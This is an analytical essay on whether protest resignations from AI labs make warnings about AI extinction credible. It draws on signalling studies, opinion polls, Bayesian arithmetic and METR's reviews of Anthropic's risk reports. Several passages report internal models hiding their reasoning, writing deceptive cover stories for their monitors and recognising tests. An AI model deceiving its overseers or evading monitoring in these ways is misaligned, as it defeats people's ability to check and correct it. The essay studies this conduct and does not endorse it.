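A resignation mainly addresses the suspicion of reporting bias, because the speaker no longer has an employer to please. But a safety researcher who was worried before he joined a lab, and then worked mostly with other worried people, may have a knowledge bias that giving up equity would not remove.

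Political scientists have since found the same pattern with party politicians. Adam Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) tested ways of correcting false rumours about President Obama's health care law, such as the claim that it set up "death panels". A correction from a Republican, whose party stood to gain from the rumour, could persuade people of either party. In *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs similarly reported that corrections worked best when they came from Republicans.

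This works only if the audience knows what the speaker's interest is, and people disagree about that in AI. An executive who warns that his product could kill everyone seems to argue against his own interest, as Napolitano did in asking for tougher courts, unless the listener thinks fear helps to sell the product. Public First polled 2,064 American adults on this for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought AI leaders who give such warnings genuinely believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone who has left and given up his shares should persuade more of that 26%, but the poll didn't test this because its question was about leaders who still run their companies.

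In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested the two kinds of costly signal in Fearon's theory. They described a hypothetical international crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and to the Israeli public. Both groups thought a leader more resolved if he made a public threat or mobilised troops. But the politicians differed a good deal in how much credit they gave these signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy. Their military and political experience mattered little. People with different views of AI may likewise disagree about how much the same resignation proves.

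### Acting on one's own advice

In *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a theory of why deeds persuade. People learn most of what they know from others, so they can be manipulated by anyone who says things he doesn't believe. They can protect themselves by looking for acts that would harm the speaker if he were lying, which Henrich called credibility-enhancing displays. For example, eating a blue mushroom is no sacrifice for someone who sincerely says it is safe, but a liar would risk poisoning himself. Spence's model also requires the signal to be harder on the pretender than on the believer. Henrich's paper is mainly theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't measure its size.

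In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign to get households to install solar panels in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents in total. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than organisers who hadn't.

The organisers had chosen whether to install panels, so those who did may simply have been keener. The researchers therefore ran three preregistered survey experiments with 1,805 people, randomly varying whether the organiser had panels, and found the effect again. The panels worked by changing what people thought the organiser believed about solar power, which is very close to sincerity as defined here.

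The comparison with resignations is imperfect. A solar organiser who has installed panels asks his neighbours to do the same, and they can see that the panels haven't damaged his roof. A researcher who leaves a lab usually asks the public to support a law or a slowdown. His example applies most directly to other researchers, whom he may be asking, if only implicitly, to leave too.

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied advisers who ignore their own advice. In *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016), participants in online experiments read about a climate researcher who urged people to save energy. If the researcher had a large carbon footprint, participants trusted the researcher less and were less inclined to save energy themselves. They repeated the test with public policies in *Climate Change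 Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support* (2019) and found that a large footprint reduced support for the policies too, but much less if the researcher had since shrunk that footprint.

That last result is encouraging for people like Coxon, who spent three years making AI models more capable before he warned about them. It is less encouraging for Hubinger, who says AI might kill everyone but works at Anthropic, much as a climate scientist might keep flying. Yet he is also speaking against his employer's apparent interest, which Walster's result suggests should help him. The two lines of research suggest opposite effects, and nobody seems to have run an experiment to show which is larger for an AI researcher. It would be easy enough to give people the same warning and vary only whether its author stayed, left with his shares or left without them.

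Experts can also be credible without any sacrifice. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of several Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to urging a particular policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Most of these studies measured opinions right after people read a short text about a stranger, so they provide little evidence about whether trust lasts once the speaker's opponents reply.

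### Colleagues and the public

The people who worked beside a resigner may react differently from the public. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez found such a difference in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), which reports four studies. In one, some students used evidence about a burglary to pick the most likely culprit from several suspects. The researchers had arranged the evidence to point to the only Black suspect. Participants then saw the response of someone who had refused to choose because the task was racist. Those who had already done the task disliked the rebel, while those who had only watched didn't. In another study, where the task was to give a speech one disagreed with, uninvolved observers preferred the rebel to someone who had obeyed.

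The people who had gone along expected the rebel to look down on them, which largely accounted for their dislike. In the last study, the dislike disappeared when participants first wrote about a trait or value that was important to them, because once they felt secure about themselves, someone else's refusal no longer threatened them.

A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab on moral grounds has two audiences, the public and his former colleagues. His resignation doesn't accuse the public of anything, because they never trained a model. But his colleagues did the work he now calls reckless, so they may look for reasons to think badly of him. They are also the people best able to confirm what he says, and they could become unwilling to do so if he impresses the public by condemning everyone who stayed.

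Hubinger, Marks and Benton all backed Coxon in public. His wording may have made that easier, because he condemned the companies but credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the stakes. Hubinger could agree with that and still say that Anthropic was trying its best. Some colleagues may well have resented Coxon in private. But Monin's studies were about liking rather than belief, and people can dislike a rebel while suspecting that he is right.

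The public can turn against a protester too. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that people were less willing to support a movement when its protests were highly disruptive or harmed others. Blocking a road may get the protester arrested, but it also delays other people. A resignation mainly hurts the person who resigns, which is probably one reason the public rarely objects to it.

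### Why so many people saw Coxon's post

Leike's resignation post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Lichtenberg reports. Sharma's, in February 2026, drew about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. By the morning of 13 September it had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's, along with 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's personal blog.

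These numbers measure attention, not belief. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. Fewer than one in 200 views of Coxon's post led to a like, and a like doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Sharma's post got about five times as many reposts per view as Coxon's, perhaps because a larger share of its smaller audience already cared about the subject.

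The equity Coxon gave up can't explain why his post first spread. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) was already reporting millions of views by the afternoon of 9 September. Coxon told Mills about the unvested shares in an interview that day. The resulting Axios story, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, described the resignation as "mega-viral" and put the views at more than 115 million. At most about a third of the post's views as of 13 September came after that story appeared. Readers did know from the start that he had given up a job, but Leike and Sharma had also given up theirs.

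Confirmation by colleagues fits the timing better. paddo thinks it was the main cause, because people inside the labs had stayed silent about earlier resignations. The Next Web had reported Hubinger's reply by 07:33 UTC on 9 September, hours after Coxon posted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for "extreme caution". But Hubinger may have replied because the post was already spreading, in which case his confirmation was partly a result of the post's success. The July letter on pacing AI also drew less attention, although far more insiders backed it.

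Coxon also had help from the press. Sceptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. Planning the publicity doesn't make a warning insincere. The press coverage must have helped in the first hour, but Hinton and Hitzig had also used The New York Times to explain their departures.

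Events that summer had made the warning easier to believe. PBS reported Coxon's post alongside security breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies had announced about a week apart. Leike and Sharma had no comparable incidents to point to. But the breaches can't be the whole explanation, because the July letter came out only a week after OpenAI disclosed its breach.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on public anger about AI data centres. Polls show opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes nationwide protests in July. People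 who are angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to share a post that makes AI companies look reckless, even if they have no particular reason to expect human extinction. This explanation fits Leike and Hinton, who spoke before data centres were a political issue. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so it is harder to tell whether his case supports the explanation.

The three resignation posts carried different messages, although Lichtenberg and paddo both treat them as nearly the same. Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and Sharma wrote of several crises at once. Coxon told readers that the people building AI think it could kill them within a few years and are afraid to say so. Coxon's message was shorter, more frightening and more personal, which probably explains some of the difference in response.

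### How attention can feed on itself

Lichtenberg also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of it. When one person voices a fear, others find it a little more plausible. Some of them repeat it, which makes it more plausible still. People may also repeat it to win approval or avoid looking callous. Berinsky found that merely repeating a rumour made people more likely to accept it, which supports one step in this process.

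Cascades can form even among people who reason well. Suppose each reader has a private hunch about whether a warning is true, and each hunch is right two times in three. The first two readers find the warning convincing and say so. The third privately doubts it, but he sees two hunches in favour and only his own against, so he should conclude that the warning is probably true. The fourth reader and everyone after him are in the same position. A thousand endorsements may then contain no more evidence than the first two. If the warning is false, the first two readers will still both misjudge it one time in nine, and everyone else will follow them.

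Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed how much popularity depends on luck in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see what other people chose. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in those eight groups, and the same song could be a hit in one and do poorly in another. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but it was very hard to predict how the others would do. Judging by the reaction, Coxon's post presumably had strong appeal, but with different luck that week it might have had 10 million views.

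Lichtenberg notes that the cascades Kuran and Sunstein describe can spread true warnings just as well as false ones, so Coxon's reach doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

A rival description, which paddo takes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is a preference cascade, in which people hide a belief they already hold until they see others admit to it. An observer can learn much more from this than from an availability cascade, because each new speaker reports an opinion they held before the post. The term suits lab employees like Hubinger, who had worked on the problem for years, but it suits the general public less well because most people had no inside knowledge to conceal. Both processes may have occurred in different parts of the audience.

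### Whether opinion changed

By the end of September 2026, pollsters had asked Americans about AI and extinction in several ways. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Politico published its Public First poll after Coxon resigned, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

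| Poll | Date | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

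The two polls from before Coxon's resignation are 26 points apart, so the wording and the sample evidently matter a great deal. The 27% and 73% in this table are therefore poor evidence that fear nearly tripled over the summer. In the Public First poll, 26 of the 63 points come from people who called the risk "moderate", and only 37% of respondents called it significant or almost certain.

Quinnipiac University did repeat one question, and in September 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question wasn't about extinction, so opinion about the worst outcomes could have changed without affecting the answers. Still, the results give no sign that Coxon, the security incidents or anything else that summer transformed opinion about AI in general.

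Other worries were high well before he resigned. In a spring survey (YouGov, 2026), 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 46% expected its effects on society to be negative. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that concern had been growing for years. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was moving too fast, a view many people had probably held since the spring.

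The September polls can't isolate Coxon's effect. On 12 September, the day before Public First began its interviews, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were also calling for a slowdown, so people who became more worried that week may have been responding to any of them.

The earlier resignations had little visible effect on public opinion. About six months after Leike and Kokotajlo left OpenAI, 36% of 1,110 American adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 the figure was 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives. If anything, concern seems to have fallen between the two surveys.

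Hinton's departure came as Britons grew more likely to see AI as an extinction risk. The share who named it among the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in May 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase*. But ChatGPT's release during that period and a recent statement about extinction signed by hundreds of other experts may also have contributed to the rise. Britons were also no more likely than before to expect extinction in their own lifetimes.

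The American increase since 2023 is almost entirely among liberals. In YouGov's figures, concern about AI ending humanity has risen to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it is 44%, a point lower than in 2023. If costly resignations had been changing minds by proving that insiders were sincere, one would expect concern to have risen at least somewhat among conservatives too. Politics may affect how people receive the signal, much as outlook did among the Israeli politicians.

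Poll respondents sacrifice nothing by stating a belief. Jain found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so nearly everyone who expected extinction still cared more about something else. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who says AI will probably destroy humanity and still uses chatbots may be sincere, but it is hard to know how firmly they hold the belief.

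### The political response

Politicians reacted to Coxon faster than to any earlier departure. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban developing models that nobody could control. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had begun drafting it before Coxon resigned, according to paddo.

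In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. Even among people who had voted for Donald Trump, more wanted a pause than wanted to continue. In a CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would get ahead.

Amodei, the chief executive of Coxon's former employer, also told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But his essay said that pacing did not mean halting training, so it stopped short of the temporary ban Coxon had suggested. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, since a chief executive preparing to sell shares takes some risk by agreeing that his product could kill people. But Amodei had already signed the July letter and published his essay before the interview,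 so Coxon can't take much credit for changing his mind.

A politician can easily respond to a frightening post with speeches and interviews. Voting for binding rules would be stronger evidence that the warning had convinced him, because it would make him enemies.

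## Does a sincere warning tell us the danger is real?

The senators who reacted to Coxon's post treated it as news about AI, although the shares he gave up were evidence only about Coxon. Someone can be certain that he meant every word and still wonder why one man's fear should change anybody else's estimate of the danger. The argument that it should goes like this:

1. The person paid a real cost.
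2. They would not have paid it without believing the warning.
3. The belief rests on inside knowledge.
4. Beliefs of that kind tend to be right.
5. So the danger deserves more credence than it had before.

An observer can doubt some of the premises and still take the danger more seriously, because if a premise fails he only returns to his original estimate. Suppose he thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real and would raise that to 40% if every premise held. He is 90% sure that the person made a real sacrifice, and 90% sure that nobody would make it without believing the warning. But he is only 60% sure that the belief rests on inside knowledge, and 60% sure that such beliefs tend to be right. If those doubts are independent, there is about a 29% chance that all four premises hold, and his estimate should rise to about 19%. Removing his doubts about the inside knowledge and its reliability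 would raise it to about 34%, while removing his doubts about the sacrifice and the person's sincerity would raise it only to about 21%.

### Sincere people who can't all be right

Coxon's departure satisfies the premises about cost and belief fairly well, but the belief that makes someone leave may be weaker than it sounds. A researcher could well quit over a 2% chance that his work will help to kill everyone, or over a 50% chance, and forfeiting his shares doesn't show which estimate he holds. Leaving isn't even a reliable sign of a higher estimate, since Hubinger put the chance above 10% and stayed. However, Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone, and a 2% chance of that would be alarming enough.

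Many people have died for opposite beliefs. Queen Mary's government burned the Protestant bishop Hugh Latimer in 1555, and Queen Elizabeth's government executed the Catholic priest Edmund Campion in 1581. Each could probably have saved himself by changing his religion, so their sincerity is about as certain as anyone's can be. But they disagreed about whether the Pope had authority over English Christians, so at least one of them was wrong.

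Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now have a milder disagreement of the same kind. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including its support for California's SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. If those costs are evidence that Amodei sincerely thinks Anthropic behaves responsibly, Coxon's lost shares are evidence that he sincerely thinks it doesn't. An observer who accepts that both men are sincere still has to find out which of them is right.

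A good reply is that Latimer and Campion had no evidence about the Pope that other educated people lacked, whereas an AI researcher may have watched a system do something the public has never heard of. The argument then depends on what the researcher knows.

### What an insider can see

AI companies do have important evidence that people who have used only their public models lack. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills's sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the humans monitoring them.

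An insider's belief may still depend little on inside evidence. The main arguments that AI could cause human extinction have been in print for years, and a researcher could find them convincing without seeing any internal tests. Coxon's fear did begin at work, with Anthropic's expectations for its next models, but those were forecasts, and his job wasn't to test whether anyone could control the models.

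Inside evidence can also be ambiguous to the people who have it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. So an insider who sounds sure is probably relying partly on his own judgement, which outsiders can't assess just by knowing that he had access.

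If ten colleagues all became frightened after reading the same internal forecast, the last nine warnings add little evidence to the first, except some assurance that the first person reported the forecast honestly.

### How often such beliefs turn out right

Many Manhattan Project physicists gave up years of their careers out of a sincere but mistaken fear that Germany would build the bomb first. The fear was reasonable when the war began, but whether it was correct depended on what the German government would decide, and physicists had no special knowledge of that. The Franck Report, written by project scientists in Chicago in 1945, was more accurate. It warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. The Chicago scientists had sacrificed almost nothing to make this prediction.

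Two cases are too few to show how often such warnings prove right. Even a long list would probably mislead, because people write books about insiders who foresaw a disaster and forget those who resigned over one that never happened.

Insiders are most reliable when they report what is already happening, such as a model deceiving its testers. A prediction of extinction depends on models continuing to improve, methods of control continuing to fail, a system gaining the means to do enormous harm, and governments reacting too late. Someone at a frontier lab may know a lot about the first two, but has no obvious advantage over outsiders in predicting how governments will react.

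No one can check extinction warnings against a track record, either, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Survival can't easily refute Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade, because even if he is right, people will still be here nine times out of ten. The Next Web pointed out that such figures aren't measurements, and that some serious researchers put the risk near zero because they don't think the field is heading for the leap in capability that others fear. The pace of AI progress in 2026 has made that reason harder to defend. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

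The claim that insiders' beliefs tend to be right therefore has moderate support. Insiders are arguably more likely than strangers to identify a hidden danger, so their fear is some evidence that the danger is real. How strong that evidence is depends partly on how many insiders there are and how the public comes to hear from the frightened ones.

### Counting resignations

Large organisations will produce some protest resignations whatever they are doing. Imagine a lab with 3,000 staff, each of whom has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning in protest even if there is no danger. On average three people will do so each year, and the probability of at least one is

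1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If real danger triples the rate of protest resignations, the probability of at least one rises to almost 100%. Someone who hears only that a researcher has resigned in protest therefore learns almost nothing about the danger, since they would very probably have heard the same thing if the danger were not real.

The total number of resignations is more useful. If the danger is real, the lab should expect nine a year instead of three, so an observer can compare how likely a given total is with and without the danger.

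| Protest resignations in a year | Effect on the odds that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | Divides them by more than 130 |
| 3 | Divides them by about 15 |
| 5 | Multiplies them by 0.6 |
| 6 | Multiplies them by 1.8 |
| 9 | Multiplies them by 49 |

An observer who initially saw a 10% chance that a lab was dangerous would raise his estimate to 84% after nine resignations. But if he were sure that only one person had resigned, he should lower his estimate, because he would expect more resignations from a dangerous lab.

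The factor of 49 is too high for any real lab, partly because people influence each other. Suppose protest resignations always come in groups of three, because each person who leaves persuades two friends. The yearly average is still three resignations without danger and nine with it, but these now come from one and three independent decisions. Nine resignations are then only about 3.7 times likelier under danger, and the observer should raise the probability of danger only to 29%. Real departures probably fall between full independence and groups of three. Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week over different issues, but the response to Coxon may well have influenced Robinson.

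False alarms also limit how much resignations can tell us. People resign because they are afraid, and a persuasive memo or a badly designed test could frighten the staff of a harmless lab. Suppose a harmless lab has a 20% chance of such a scare in a given year, and a scare triples the resignation rate just as real danger would. Nine resignations would then multiply the odds of danger by less than five, and ninety wouldn't do much better, because the factor can never exceed five. Many resignations can prove that the staff are frightened without showing whether the danger is real.

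The result also depends on the usual rate, which nobody knows. If it were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and danger still tripled it, nine resignations would be about eight times as likely without danger as with it, because a dangerous lab would be expected to lose about 18 people.

Departures also give the public a biased sample of opinion, because people who think the danger is small rarely leave a well-paid job to say so. Suppose the staff's estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 5% but vary widely, and only those who put it above 30% resign. Every resignation letter will then come from someone in that group, whatever the true chance is.

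### What the people who stay may think

The factor of 49 already accounts for the 2,991 people who didn't resign. Each of the nine departures triples the odds of danger, so the departures alone would multiply the odds by almost 20,000. Each person who stays lowers the odds by only about 0.2%, but together those who stay lower them by a factor of about 400. That factor is large because the example assumes that danger triples the resignation rate. If frightened employees mostly stay and try to help, their staying is much weaker evidence against danger.

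Evidence from 2026 suggests that many employees who doubt the models are safe do stay. More than two dozen sources told Mills in November about a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely. Several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

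These statements are anonymous, and a journalist writing about worried employees will naturally speak to worried employees. Two dozen people would be less than 1% of a staff of 3,000, and some of Mills's sources didn't work at either company. The report shows that not everyone who stayed is calm, but it can't establish what a typical employee thinks.

The companies' replies add some evidence that the danger is real, since neither seems to have called the worry absurd. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic, by then a listed company with shareholders to reassure, said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the hardest safety work is still ahead. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

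We would learn more from a secret ballot, like the Chicago poll of 1945, than from any number of resignations or interviews. A lab could ask its staff how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they have personally seen that bears on it, and whether they want training to stop. Staff who disagree with Coxon could then say so without arguing with him in public.

### The demand for specifics

Several journalists thought Coxon should have brought evidence. In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't shared emails, screenshots or examples of executives disregarding warning signs, and hadn't named a project that someone could shut down. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News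 said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed only public information about their practices. Forlini still credited him with giving up his shares and with making it easier for other researchers to speak.

They are right that the post contains little an investigator could use. Forlini went slightly too far in writing that he suggested no new legislation, since he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban. But even a reader fully convinced of his honesty can't learn from the post which safeguard failed, or when.

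Coxon's defenders can reply that he wasn't alleging a hidden crime. The Next Web understood him to be saying that the labs' safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure of the race between them. Anyone can watch that race, because the companies announce their models and say what they hope to build. In February, Anthropic had publicly dropped a commitment to act unilaterally under its safety policy. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan was also public. Leaked emails might make the story more vivid, but persuading someone who doubts that the race is dangerous would take an argument about AI.

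This reply works, but if everyone can see the race, Coxon's inside knowledge adds little, and his resignation is mainly a reason to look at public facts again. Only the claim in his post about senior people's private fears depended on access. His colleagues gave that claim some support, but it is about what people believe, so it can't show that they are right.

The lack of documents is only weak evidence that Coxon had none, because confidentiality agreements and the limits of whistleblower law both discourage people from posting them. If 80% of people with damaging documents would keep them private, a post without documents lowers the odds that its author has any by only a fifth.

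Coxon may also have had no decisive document because none exists. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that summer, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. The companies' claims about safety are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. People who demand proof from Coxon may be asking for something his former employer doesn't have either.

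### David Parnas's eight essays

A resignation can come with an argument that others can check. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", to develop it. The computer scientist David Parnas was one of nine experts hired to advise on the software that would run the battle. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (The New York Times, 1985) reported that the work paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter.

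Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and infer how the bridge will behave under those in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one that works in a thousand tests can fail badly in the next. Programmers make up for this by testing software under realistic conditions and repairing it in use. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

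The Star Wars software would have had to tell warheads from decoys without knowing in advance what either looked like, using whatever sensors and computers the enemy had not yet destroyed. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and a real war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix a mistake. Parnas concluded that nobody could have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work.

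A reader can assess his point about testing without knowing his motives, and it would be just as good if he had resigned because he was bored. Resigning meant giving up a consulting fee, which was a small sacrifice. He did say that he had worked on military projects for years and didn't object to weapons in general, which helped with readers who might otherwise have taken him for a pacifist.

Other experts could also say exactly where they disagreed with him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, some of his fellow panellists thought he had been too hasty, because the panel's purpose was to find such problems and try to solve them. The press report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* describes him debating critics before a Senate subcommittee. The panel continued without him as the Eastport Study Group, and its *A Report to the Director, Strategic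 Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) took a more favourable view of the software than he had. The United States never built the full shield, so no attack ever tested his prediction.

Publishing the essays therefore didn't settle the dispute, but it gave outsiders something better to discuss than Parnas's character. His resignation drew attention to them. The interviewer in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987) noted that the resignation had received extensive coverage in North America and Europe. Eight essays on software engineering would be unlikely to have received that much coverage on their own.

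An AI researcher could write something similar without revealing any secrets. The researcher who told Mills that smarter models will trick their makers was making roughly Parnas's point, that the decisive test can't take place until it is too late to repair the system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A critic could start there and work out how much the tests can still show. The case would be harder to make than Parnas's, because he only had to show that nobody could trust the shield, while someone predicting extinction also has to show that untrustworthy AI would be catastrophic.

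### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can assess the danger without anyone giving up a career. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report tried to show that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, was low as of July. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had previously rated the risk "very low". The risk report divides its case into numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Critics can dispute these claims one at a time, as Parnas's critics could with his.

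In October, three METR researchers assessed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

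The review doesn't contradict Coxon's warning, since he was worried about what the labs would build by the end of the decade and METR was assessing models that existed in July. It also gives his worry some support. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, and METR's later assessment found that improvement had sped up. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

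Nobody had to resign for the public to learn this, and METR's researchers don't need to prove their sincerity by losing money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) instead recommends that evaluators neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. An evaluator who has never owned shares in the company has no investment to protect, and so can't show sincerity by giving one up.

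Independence is still hard to achieve. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and an accountant with similar friendships at a client would have to step aside. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review's criticisms suggest that METR wasn't simply doing Anthropic a favour. But if Anthropic had stopped the review, readers might not have known about it.

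The October review was also fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much deeper access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see, much as Coxon's readers have to trust his. A similar problem arose in May, when METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report partly because of evidence that the report didn't contain.

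Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could judge for themselves whether the evidence supported its conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies.

Warnings from employees can still help evaluators decide where to look. METR can't easily test Coxon's claim about what executives say in private. But Mills's sources say the newest internal models invent cover stories for their reasoning. An evaluator with access to those models could investigate this claim and publish any examples it found.

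## How critics explain departures away

Few of Coxon's critics waited for an evaluator to test his claims. Many reframed his resignation, attributing it to something other than danger, as people have done with dissenting scientists since 1944. Some reframings are true. Hinton, for example, was ready to retire. But each depends on particular facts, and a critic can say in advance what evidence would establish them.

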